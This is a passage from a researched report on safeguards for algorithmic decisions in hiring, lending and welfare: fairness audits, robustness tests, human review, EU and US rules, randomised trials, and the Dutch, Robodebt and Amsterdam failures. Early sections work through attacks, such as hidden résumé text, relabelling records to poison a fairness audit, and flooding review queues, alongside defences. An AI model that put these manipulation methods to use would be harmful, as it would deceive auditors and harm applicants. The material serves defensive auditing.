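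If the employer rejects everyone the detector flags, the impact ratio falls only from 0.75 to about 0.73, because most of the flagged applicants would have been rejected anyway. An audit of selection rates could easily miss such a small change. The auditor has to compare false alarms directly by checking a sample of flagged files from each group. Scoring only the visible text avoids the problem.

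An attacker can also target a fairness measure by poisoning data, which means corrupting the records that a model learns from or an auditor uses. Suppose an employer sets each group's threshold so that 40% of the group's good employees fall below it. The employer's records contain 50 good employees from group B, 20 of them below the threshold. Someone with access to the records relabels 15 of those 20 as poor performers.

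The measured false negative rate for B is now 5 out of 35, or 14%. To bring it back to 40%, the employer raises B's threshold until 14 of the 35 fall below it. The true rate is then 58%, because 29 of the 50 good employees are below the threshold, but the audit shows 40%. If the employer has 1,000 records, the attacker has altered only 1.5% of them, so overall accuracy would barely change.

Small groups are the easiest targets because changing a few records can shift their rates a lot. The employer can protect itself by logging changes to past ratings and by checking the fairness measure against labels from another source, such as a work test. A robustness tester can also alter a few records to see how much the measure changes.

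### What reviewers can see

Human review makes up for a weakness in a model only if the manipulation leaves something for a person to notice.

| Manipulation | What the reviewer sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a résumé | An ordinary page | Comparing the file's text with the page |
| A visible instruction to the software | An odd sentence | Reading the résumé |
| A slightly overstated income | A plausible number | A payslip or tax record |
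| Tiny changes to a medical image | An ordinary scan | A reading made without the model's suggestion |
| Hundreds of copied applications | One ordinary application at a time | Comparing applications with one another |

Deferring borderline cases to a person can stop an attacker from getting automatic approval. The lender in the earlier linear example approves anyone who scores at least 0.50, and an attacker can raise a score by at most 0.16. If the lender sends every score from 0.50 to 0.66 to a person, an applicant whose honest score is below 0.50 cannot get automatic approval under that threat model. The reviewer still needs a payslip or other evidence to discover the false figures. Widening the review range this far also sends many honest borrowers to review.

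Attackers can exploit human review by making reviewers too busy to check claims properly. A claim only has to look uncertain to reach a reviewer, which usually takes a smaller change than winning automatic approval. Suppose an agency has 500 hours to review 2,000 deferred claims, or 15 minutes for each. An attacker who submits 3,000 more borderline claims cuts that to six minutes. Fraudulent claims are then more likely to get through, and honest claimants either wait longer or get a hurried decision.

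When a model defers suspicious claims to human reviewers, an attacker can flood the review queue. If the agency automatically approves claims that overflow the queue, the attacker can win approval this way, and if it refuses them, the attacker can get other people's claims refused. Grouping near-identical claims, limiting how many one source can submit, and keeping a minimum review time even if the queue grows is safer. Robustness testers should include flooding in the threat model and measure how many planted errors reviewers catch during a surge, because a test of the model alone would count every deferred attack as a successful defence, even if reviewers would have missed it.

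### Passing findings from one safeguard to another

Auditors can use override records to decide what to examine next. If recruiters keep reversing rejections of people with foreign qualifications, auditors should next compare errors for that group with those for other applicants, even if the law doesn't require it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides to detect reviewers' biases and to improve the model.

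An override suggests a possible problem for auditors to investigate but doesn't prove that one exists. Workers in Allegheny County believed that the tool gave higher scores to families who used public benefits. But according to county documentation cited by Cheng and colleagues, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. Both could be true if families who receive benefits are also more likely to have other records that raise the score, such as criminal history. An auditor could test this by comparing families with similar allegations but different records.

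Findings from one safeguard can also help another. Manipulated files that fooled the model make realistic planted cases for testing reviewers, and odd files that reviewers notice can suggest new attacks for the tester to try. If an audit finds more errors in one group, the agency can use that result to decide which claims need extra review. Sharing findings needs some care, because a tester who knows only about past tricks will miss new ones, and reviewers who hear that one group has more errors may become suspicious of its members.

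### Retraining on decisions the model influenced

The riskiest exchange is to retrain the model on reviewers' final decisions as if they were all correct. In the earlier benefits agency example, with 10,000 claims, the model made 560 errors. Reviewers corrected 240 of them and added 80 new ones, leaving 400 wrong decisions. Of those, 320 match the model's original output because either no one reviewed the claim or the reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation.

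If the agency treats its final decisions as the correct answers, the old model appears to be wrong only in the 320 cases where reviewers overrode it. Its measured error rate is then 3.2%, although the true rate is 5.6%. A new model that learns to repeat the 320 mistakes that survived review will be scored as correct on all of them. A fairness audit that uses the same records will also miss any of those mistakes that fall mainly on one group.

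Using later outcomes as labels doesn't completely solve the problem, because decisions affect those outcomes. Cheng and colleagues note that closing a child's case probably makes foster care less likely and a second report more likely. Jobindex trained its recommender on candidates' feedback, but only candidates whom recruiters had contacted could give feedback, and 71% of those contacted during the study didn't respond. If neither the model nor the recruiter picks someone, there is no evidence that they would have been suitable.

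An agency can limit the damage by recording whether a person decided each case, whether that person saw a recommendation, and which version of the model produced it. It can also have experts decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's output, and keep those claims out of the training data. In a sample of 500, it would expect to find about 28 model errors. That would put the true error rate between roughly 4% and 8%, enough to show that 3.2% was too low.

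## What does the law require, and what happens after launch?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring all three safeguards, but its main rules for systems that help make decisions about people don't apply until December 2027. The US state rules compared below mostly give people notice and some chance of human review, and require little testing. Under all of these rules, much still depends on what an organisation does after launch, when a new threshold or a heavier caseload can make earlier tests out of date.

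### The EU AI Act

Under the Act, most systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or decide who gets public benefits are high-risk. In the Act's terms, the company that builds a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. For the résumé screener, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
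|---|---|---|
| 10 | Vendor | Examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
| 14 | Vendor | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Vendor | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause errors |
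| 26 | Employer | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff with authority to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| 72 | Vendor | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use |

None of these articles sets a maximum gap between groups, a minimum resistance to attack or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but they are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 10, 14, 15 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and welfare systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 72 wasn't postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems were postponed too, so Article 72 probably has little effect on a screener until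 December 2027.

A vendor that starts selling a screener before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption could discourage vendors from fixing an unfair model, because a big enough fix would make the full requirements apply.

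Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, which is hard for a regulator to check. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see whether an employer assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether that reviewer could catch and reverse a mistake. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the problem, but the experiments with radiologists and physicians support the argument. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would produce better evidence, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

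### When only the user changes something

For many modern screeners, one company supplies a language model, another builds the screener around it, and the employer uses the result. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through the Act's requirements for such a system with staff from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The company that builds the screener is responsible for the screener's compliance, but it may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. If it can't, less information reaches the employer overseeing the system and applicants who want to understand a decision.

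The employer also has to give information to the vendor. Suppose the vendor audited the screener with a minimum score of 50 out of 100 for an interview. The employer gets too many interviews at that score and raises the minimum to 60 and then, in a busy season, to 70, while the model and the applicants stay the same.

| Minimum score | Selected from group A (6,000 applicants) | Selected from group B (4,000 applicants) | Impact ratio |
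|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,400 (40%) | 1,310 (32.8%) | 0.82 |
| 60 | 1,200 (20%) | 600 (15%) | 0.75 |
| 70 | 300 (5%) | 132 (3.3%) | 0.66 |

The system passes the four-fifths rule in the vendor's audit, but as the employer uses it, it fails at both of the higher thresholds. A modest difference between groups' average scores often becomes a larger relative difference in their selection rates when the threshold is high. The robustness test is also out of date, because the tester planted hidden text in résumés that scored below 50, and the applicants who now have most to gain from hidden text score just below 70.

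Under the AI Act, an employer takes on the vendor's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning roughly a change that the vendor's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Moving a threshold that the vendor designed to be adjustable probably doesn't qualify, so the employer would remain a deployer. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to process sensitive data to look for bias but doesn't require them to. The employer may therefore have no specific duty to repeat the audit after moving the threshold, and the vendor may not know about the change. The same problem can arise when the workflow changes, for example if a manager cuts the time for each review from 15 minutes to three.

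The vendor could close much of this gap by stating in its instructions which thresholds it has tested, since Article 26 obliges the employer to follow those instructions. The contract could also require the employer to report changes and specify who pays for retesting. If the employer has kept past scores, it can recalculate the impact ratio as in the table above, at almost no cost, before moving the threshold.

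### US rules

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required organisations to manage the risks of high-risk systems, but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, but the privacy association IAPP still gave that date in late November.

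Colorado's law doesn't require a fairness audit or a robustness test, but it defines "meaningful human review" unusually well. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Requiring reviewers to consider primary evidence fits the research on child-welfare workers, who could check the risk score against the original records. But people get this review only if they ask for it after an adverse decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If they ask as rarely as Medicare patients appeal denials, most mistakes will go unreviewed.

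Colorado's law requires vendors to tell users about important updates, including changes to default settings, but doesn't require users to tell vendors when they change a setting themselves. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the vendor and the user. A vendor isn't liable under this law for a use that it didn't intend, document, configure or contract for, so an employer that picks an unapproved threshold could bear the blame alone.

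Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems and doesn't let individuals sue over violations.

Colorado also has to decide how much a tool must influence a decision for the law to apply. An October draft of the state's rules presumes enough influence if a person looked at the tool's output and the decision agreed with it. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this would cover a reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion. It would, but agreement alone can't show whether a reviewer was independent. The draft lets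 employers rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which would give them a reason to record reviewers' decisions before showing reviewers the tool's recommendation.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, they apply only if the system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter meets these conditions for every applicant, California's rules don't cover the screener, but Colorado's still could.

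Businesses covered by the California rules generally have to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. There is an exception for a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a useful incentive to test their tools, because they would need good results to rely on the exception. But it also lets them substitute testing for human review, and a tool that is accurate and even-handed overall can still reject someone because it misread a date.

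California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to give notice when they use AI. Illinois doesn't require employers to test their AI screeners, but an employer is still liable if its screener discriminates.

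The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends evaluating an AI system's fairness, security and resilience, defining how people will oversee the system, and monitoring it after launch. It also recommends checking whether the tests are effective, which few laws require.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Human review | Evidence that either works |
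|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (hiring, credit, welfare) | Main duties start 2 December 2027 | Required of the vendor | Vendor must make oversight possible and employer must assign it | Vendor must document its tests, but reviewers have no required catch rate |
| Colorado | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not required | On request after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | Records of compliance only |
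| California privacy rules | Start 1 January 2027 | Needed in practice to use the hiring exception | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions | Needed in practice to use the hiring exception |
| Illinois | In force | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

### Monitoring after launch

To monitor the system, the employer should log each applicant's original file, the text that the software extracted, the model version, the threshold, the score, the recommendation, the final decision and who made it. Later it can add outcomes, such as a supervisor's rating. The AI Act requires employers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and Colorado requires records for three years. It may take a year to learn whether a new employee does the job well, so an employer that deletes everything after six months can't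 compare the logs with the employee's performance.

The next step is to watch for changes in the data. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share at launch:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of applicants scored low, 32% scored in the middle and 18% scored high enough for an interview at launch. A year later, the shares are 40%, 32% and 28%. The index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.044, or about 0.07. Analysts often treat anything below 0.1 as stable, yet the share of applicants getting an interview has risen by more than half. The employer should therefore also track selection rates directly and find out why they rose, since better applicants, chatbot-written résumés and hidden text could each raise them.

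The employer also has to compare groups regularly without reacting to every chance variation. Suppose a screener selects 18% of each group in the long run, and assesses 600 applicants from A and 400 from B each quarter. In about 11% of quarters, one group's rate will by chance fall below four fifths of the other's. An employer that ordered a new audit every time would have at least one false alarm in more than a third of years. Comparing a full year of applicants reduces the chance of a false alarm to about one in 700, but a real problem can take longer to show up. A sensible compromise is to have someone look into a low quarterly ratio, and order a full audit if the ratio for the past 12 months is low.

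The employer should decide in advance what will trigger each response, because after a bad result managers will be tempted to explain it away.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to change the threshold | Recalculate group selection rates from past scores first, then audit the new decisions |
| The vendor changes the model or the text-extraction software | Repeat the fairness audit and the robustness test, and plant new errors for reviewers |
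| More files score differently when the software reads only the visible text | Run a new robustness test that includes the latest tricks |
| The 12-month impact ratio falls below the agreed limit | Carry out a full fairness audit, including errors as well as selection rates |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors, or their time per case drops sharply | Reduce the caseload and review a sample of recent decisions again |
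| There is evidence of serious harm | Suspend the system and re-examine the affected cases |

Under Article 26, an employer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the vendor and the regulator. Suspension is realistic only if the employer has another way to decide. Reading 11,000 applications for five minutes each would take about 917 hours. If the threshold caused the problem, the employer could instead return to the last one that passed an audit. Or it could keep the screener's acceptances and have people read only the rejected applications while it investigates.

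### Group data and small organisations

Comparing groups requires data that many applicants don't want to give and that privacy law restricts. EU law specially protects data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not data on sex or age. Since July 2026, the AI Act has allowed employers, as well as vendors, to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

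They also can't give other parties access to the data, which makes an independent audit harder. An employer could run the auditor's calculations on its own computers and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would have to trust that the employer used the right records. Before deleting the individual records, the employer should save the number of applicants from each group in each score band, because it couldn't check a new threshold later with only the number selected.

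Small organisations may have too little data to detect some gaps in selection rates reliably, and no legal exemption can fix that. An employer with 100 applicants a year would need about 19 years of data to reliably detect a gap between selection rates of 20% and 15%. The European Union lets small and mid-sized vendors use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, which reduces paperwork. California's rules leave out many small businesses, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. According to Crenshaw, Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses.

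A small employer can still ask the vendor for audit results at several thresholds and choose a threshold within the tested range. It can also submit a few dozen paired résumés and check whether hidden text changes a score. These tests would reveal only large faults. But reading 100 applications for five minutes each takes just over eight hours, so a small employer may not need a screener.

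## Do the combined safeguards reduce harm in real decisions?

No published experiment shows whether fairness audits, robustness tests and human review reduce harm when an organisation uses all three. The closest evidence comes from three large randomised trials, in which people with an AI tool did about as well as people without one, or better. Inquiries into failed government systems show how safeguards break down, but not how often they work.

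### What a direct test would compare

A direct test would run eight versions of the same decision system, with no safeguards, each one alone, each pair and all three. Researchers would assign the versions at random and count the people harmed under each. For the résumé screener, work tests could again show how many rejected applicants would have been good at the job. Researchers shouldn't judge the versions by impact ratios or override rates, because a safeguard can change those figures without helping anyone.

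The researchers could vary human review from case to case within one employer. They couldn't do that with an audit or a robustness test, because a fix to the model affects every applicant, so they would have to randomise whole employers. That makes the trial large. Suppose 5% of decisions harm someone and one safeguard would reduce that to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of decisions needed with the safeguard, and again without it, is

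n = 7.84 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96] / 0.01² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of decisions per employer and ρ is the share of outcome variation that lies between employers. If m is 500 and ρ is 0.01, n is about 40,000 decisions, or 81 employers. About 160 employers would be enough to test all three safeguards, because each safeguard would be in place at half of them. Finding out whether one safeguard changes another's effect by a percentage point would take about four times as many employers.

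A trial may also make robustness testing look more effective than it would be if every employer adopted it. A résumé-writing service that finds its hidden text no longer works at protected employers may send its clients to unprotected ones.

Leaving a group without safeguards may also be unethical or illegal. Researchers could instead introduce the safeguards at one employer after another, in random order, so that everyone gets them eventually. The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending came close to varying one safeguard, since some professionals saw a model that used gender and nationality and others saw one that didn't. But the applicants were participants in an experiment, and none of them lost a job or a loan.

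### Two trials in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a risk score at a child-protection agency in a large Colorado county for 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers review every report of possible abuse or neglect and investigate roughly 30% of them. Like the similar tool in Allegheny County, the tool scores each child's risk of removal from home. It relies mostly on the family's history with the agency and uses no information about the current allegation, which the team hears in full.

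Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in total, to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden from them. The teams made every decision themselves and could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records to get a measure of harm that didn't depend on the agency's own decisions.

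Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), with a 95% confidence interval from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. The estimated reduction was 29% in an earlier draft. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was narrowly significant (p = 0.046).

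The index calls for some caution because Grimon and Mills chose its six components in advance but not the method of combining them. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before an experiment, also lists many other outcomes over several follow-up periods, which raises the risk of a chance finding. On the other hand, all six components moved in the right direction. A fault also kept the team from seeing the scores of 11% of the children assigned to have one, and those children did no better than the comparison group.

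The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, but the researchers withdrew it after tracing it to a software error. The sample included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, and the gap almost disappeared with the tool. Some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

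Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a similar trial in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, though the trial could have missed a moderate change in a small group.

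The two agencies seem to have used their scores differently. In Colorado, the teams didn't investigate more high-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills think the score mainly saved them from searching through family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. In Northampton County, supervisors acted more often on high scores. The measures of success also differ. The Colorado trial found no significant change in later reports, which Grimon and Mills consider a noisy measure because it depends on who is in a position to report. Fewer reports about a child in foster care may also be partly due to the child's absence from home, and removal can itself cause harm.

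The Colorado trial wasn't fully independent, because it belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool. Grimon and Mills mention a third trial, at another agency, that randomised by team and day. Families who came back could switch groups, the pandemic disrupted the work, and the trial was too small to measure harm to children.

### AI-supported breast screening

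The largest trial is MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening with 105,915 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

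The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They are a good measure of harm because they include the cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that test. They couldn't show that AI support prevented interval cancers.

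Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity), and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups (specificity). These figures and the number of interval cancers imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The gain in sensitivity therefore came mostly from the roughly 80 extra cancers, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have made the woman ill.

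The hospitals cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a detectable increase in missed cancers. Removing a reader may not be safe at every hospital, however. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions showed that inexperienced readers are much easier to mislead.

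The researchers also didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can audit the results for those groups. An overall improvement could hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a tenth of the women belonged to one ethnic group, and their interval cancers doubled from 9 to 18 while everyone else's fell from 84 to 64. The total would still fall from 93 to 82. There is no sign that this happened, and the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, but nobody can rule it out from the trial's data.

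### Why the trials don't isolate the safeguards

All three trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so they couldn't measure the effect of human review. That would have required a group in which the AI decided alone, which Grimon and Mills considered legally and practically infeasible. They instead estimated from their trial's data that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done by itself, in both child safety and equity. This estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened to children whose cases the workers decided differently than the tool would have.

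MASAI varied the amount of human review, but it also gave the radiologists marks on the images. The marks might have prevented some misses that losing a second reader would otherwise have caused. A trial with separate groups for the triage and the marks could measure each effect on its own.

The trials provide even less evidence about fairness audits. The Colorado tool's developers left out race, ethnicity and disability as inputs, but the trial tested only the finished tool, so it doesn't show whether a version that included them would have done worse or just as well. Robustness testing was barely relevant in these trials, because families can't easily edit the agency's records about them and women attending screening have no reason to fool the software. Job and loan applicants do have a reason to fool such software, so employers and lenders can't assume they would see the same benefits.

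There is some broader evidence on human review, but it isn't reassuring. *READY or Not* (2026), on testing AI agents before companies use them, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The child-protection workers may have been an exception because they, like Allegheny County's, had information the tool lacked.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

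The Dutch tax office had a form of human review when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, a self-learning model ranked benefit claims by risk and officials examined the riskiest ones. Part of the fault was in how the model selected claims, which officials couldn't easily see from the claims themselves.

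According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the State Auditor Service and the Dutch data protection authority later found that one algorithm had treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. A fairness audit by nationality would probably have exposed the pattern, and an auditor with access to the list of inputs would hardly have needed one. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) found that oversight bodies, journalists and politicians couldn't get meaningful information about the model.

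Parents couldn't correct the errors either. The tax office refused to tell them which information was false or which document was missing, so even those who challenged the decision had little to argue against. Dozens of complaints in early 2021 led the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to open an investigation, but most of the damage had been done long before.

Officials acted slowly on what they knew. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the tax office should have deleted unlawfully held nationality data in 2014 but still had it for 1.4 million people in 2018. It finished deleting the data in mid-2020. The government resigned in January 2021. A later parliamentary inquiry, described in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined fraud policy as a whole, including parliament's own part in it, and not only the algorithm. In its annual report for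 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because of a simple calculation. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the scheme spread their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and then received benefits for 13 fortnights while correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives them $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The scheme would then count $13,000 as undeclared income and send them a debt notice.

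APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, says the official inquiry found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that one phase of the scheme had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people, so debts based on wrong data went out with no review. This is worse than the rushed checks the EDPS describes, in which staff at least handled the notices.

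The most useful check was a legal one. More careful reviewers might have caught many individual errors by asking for payslips. But if managers had told them only to check that the software had applied the formula correctly, they would have approved nearly every notice, because the software usually did apply it correctly. A fairness audit might have found no gap between groups, and a robustness test would have been irrelevant, since the people affected weren't trying to manipulate anything.

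The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, an account by a political party, says the government received legal advice in 2014 that the law didn't allow averaging. It also describes a pilot that year in which automated debts came out 13% higher than debts calculated by hand. Officials should have asked which figure was right, but they counted the difference towards expected savings of $1.5 billion. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, and it eventually claimed $1.7 billion from 453,000 people.

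The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some of them for more review of automated decisions. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the resulting reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural reasons why such schemes arise. The 2014 pilot supports that view, because the officials who wanted the savings ignored its warning and could also have ignored the warning that another check would have produced.

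### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid harm. In 2019 it began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations had found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

Smart Check used many of the safeguards that experts recommend. Its model was interpretable and used 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official description of Smart Check, lists three stages of human review for a flagged application. One employee checked whether it was worth investigating, another investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions on automation bias.

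Before using the model on anyone, Amsterdam tested it on past applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. The city shared code and aggregate results with the journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which gives these figures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
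| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged.

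Engineers then reweighted the past cases in the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had contained serious errors and more to non-Western applicants whose applications had been sound. The gap nearly vanished in a new test. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined, grew.

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new model. The bias seemed to return in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with real problems, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). One likely reason is that over half of the past cases used for training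 had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

The city disagrees in part, saying on its openresearch.amsterdam project page that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports worked from detailed counts, so its account of the errors is probably more reliable, but the city was reasonable to call the bias analysis inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, which isn't quite statistically significant. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them during the pilot.

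The audit found possible discrimination, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, responded within months by stopping the pilot in November 2023. It is less clear how much the human reviewers helped, because the bias figures describe the model's flags and don't show how many wrongly flagged people the first reviewer spared from a full investigation.

Stopping Smart Check didn't make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has repeatedly postponed it.

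### Incident records and before-and-after comparisons

Collecting more such cases would not reliably show whether organisations with more safeguards had fewer serious failures, because incident databases contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported, often in the press. If a reviewer corrects a mistake and nobody reports it, the databases have no entry for it. They also don't record how many systems ran without an incident, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

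Safeguards can make an organisation look worse by exposing more of its failures. Suppose 100 agencies without safeguards have 20 harmful failures, and 30% are discovered. Another 100 agencies have safeguards that halve the failures to 10, but their audits and records reveal 60% of them. Each group has six known failures, so a researcher comparing those counts would conclude that the safeguards did nothing.

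Reports also disagree about the scale of the harm. In accounts of the Dutch scandal, the number of affected parents ranges from over 20,000 to nearly 35,000. For Michigan's unemployment system, Raji and colleagues report over 20,000 false fraud flags, while the Pulitzer Center's article reports 40,000. Incident records can show what goes wrong, but they can't show that one set of safeguards works better than another.

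Comparing an organisation before and after it introduces safeguards avoids some of these problems but adds others. Organisations often act after an unusually bad period, when results would probably have improved anyway. An agency that averages 100 wrongful refusals a month might bring in human review after a month with 130. If the next month is an average one, refusals will have fallen by 23% even if the review had no effect. Better checking can also uncover errors that nobody counted before, so a successful safeguard may appear to increase errors.

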